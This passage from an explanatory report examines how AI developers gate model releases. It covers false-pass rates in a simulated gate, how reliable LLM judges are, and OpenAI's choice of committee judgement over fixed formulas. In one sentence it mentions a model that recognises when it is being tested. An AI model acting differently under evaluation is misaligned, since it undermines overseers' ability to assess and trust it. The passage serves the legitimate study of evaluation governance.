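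Running both versions on the same cases could reduce that number, but AGO treats the two sets of results as independent. Zeloni and colleagues call this cautious because it overstates the uncertainty and so sends more versions to review or blocks them. The overstated uncertainty does send more versions to review under the stricter profile. However, it also pulls ρ towards the middle, which makes it harder to reach the 0.8 needed for a block.

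The simulation ends when a version goes to review, so the final false-pass rate depends on the reviewers. With 200 cases, AGO sent 41.6% of the worse versions to review. If reviewers released half of them, 43% of all worse versions would pass, more than under the simple rule without review.

The simulation also assumed correct scoring. Zeloni and colleagues tested LLM judges on 1,200 answers from a public benchmark, asking whether each answer kept to its source documents. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, a cheap judge scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.78. GPT-4o's results ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on questions written by experts. The cheap judge's replies were always well formed, so its output gave no sign that it was barely better than guessing. AGO's users must therefore check a judge against human labels for each new client before its scores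 can affect a decision, using at least 100 cases if the judge will have substantial influence.

### Judgement or a formula

OpenAI gives several reasons for not using a fixed formula. Its automated evaluations measure only proxies for a dangerous capability. Better tools and prompting can also reveal abilities that testers missed, so OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the governance framework, OpenAI also says that some evaluations can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it. A rule that counted every evaluation equally would not reflect this difference.

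OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives the broader reason that each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI aspires to have one before it continues any major training run that uses reinforcement learning.

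These are good reasons to consider more than pass rates. A formula can account for a faulty judge or a model that recognises tests only if someone has measured the effect.

The main objection is that judgement without a stated standard commits the developer to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but criticizes its sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance. Two committees could read the same evidence, require different degrees of confidence and both comply. OpenAI also says it wants evaluations with high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed dangers), but sets no figure for either.

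OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Because the limit depends on a competitor's future decisions, nobody can calculate its false-pass rate.

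A committee that relies on judgement can also decide which evidence matters after seeing the results. If it can discount any evaluation that goes badly, a pass-all rule gradually becomes a pass-any rule. OpenAI can reduce this risk by stating in advance which tests count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High and Critical biological capabilities from "additional informational assessments".

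A developer can combine both approaches by fixing a rule in advance and allowing the committee only to stop models that pass it. Like any extra requirement in a pass-all gate, the committee's veto cannot raise the chance of a false pass, but it causes more false rejections. OpenAI uses this kind of judgement when it assumes a model has a dangerous capability that it cannot rule out. Allowing a committee to release a model that failed the rule makes false passes more likely and false rejections less likely.

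The developer could measure that chance as it would for any other gate, by including models with known flaws among those the committee reviews. If the committee approved none of 20 independently chosen flawed models, the developer could be 95% confident that the committee's false-pass rate for such models was below 14%.
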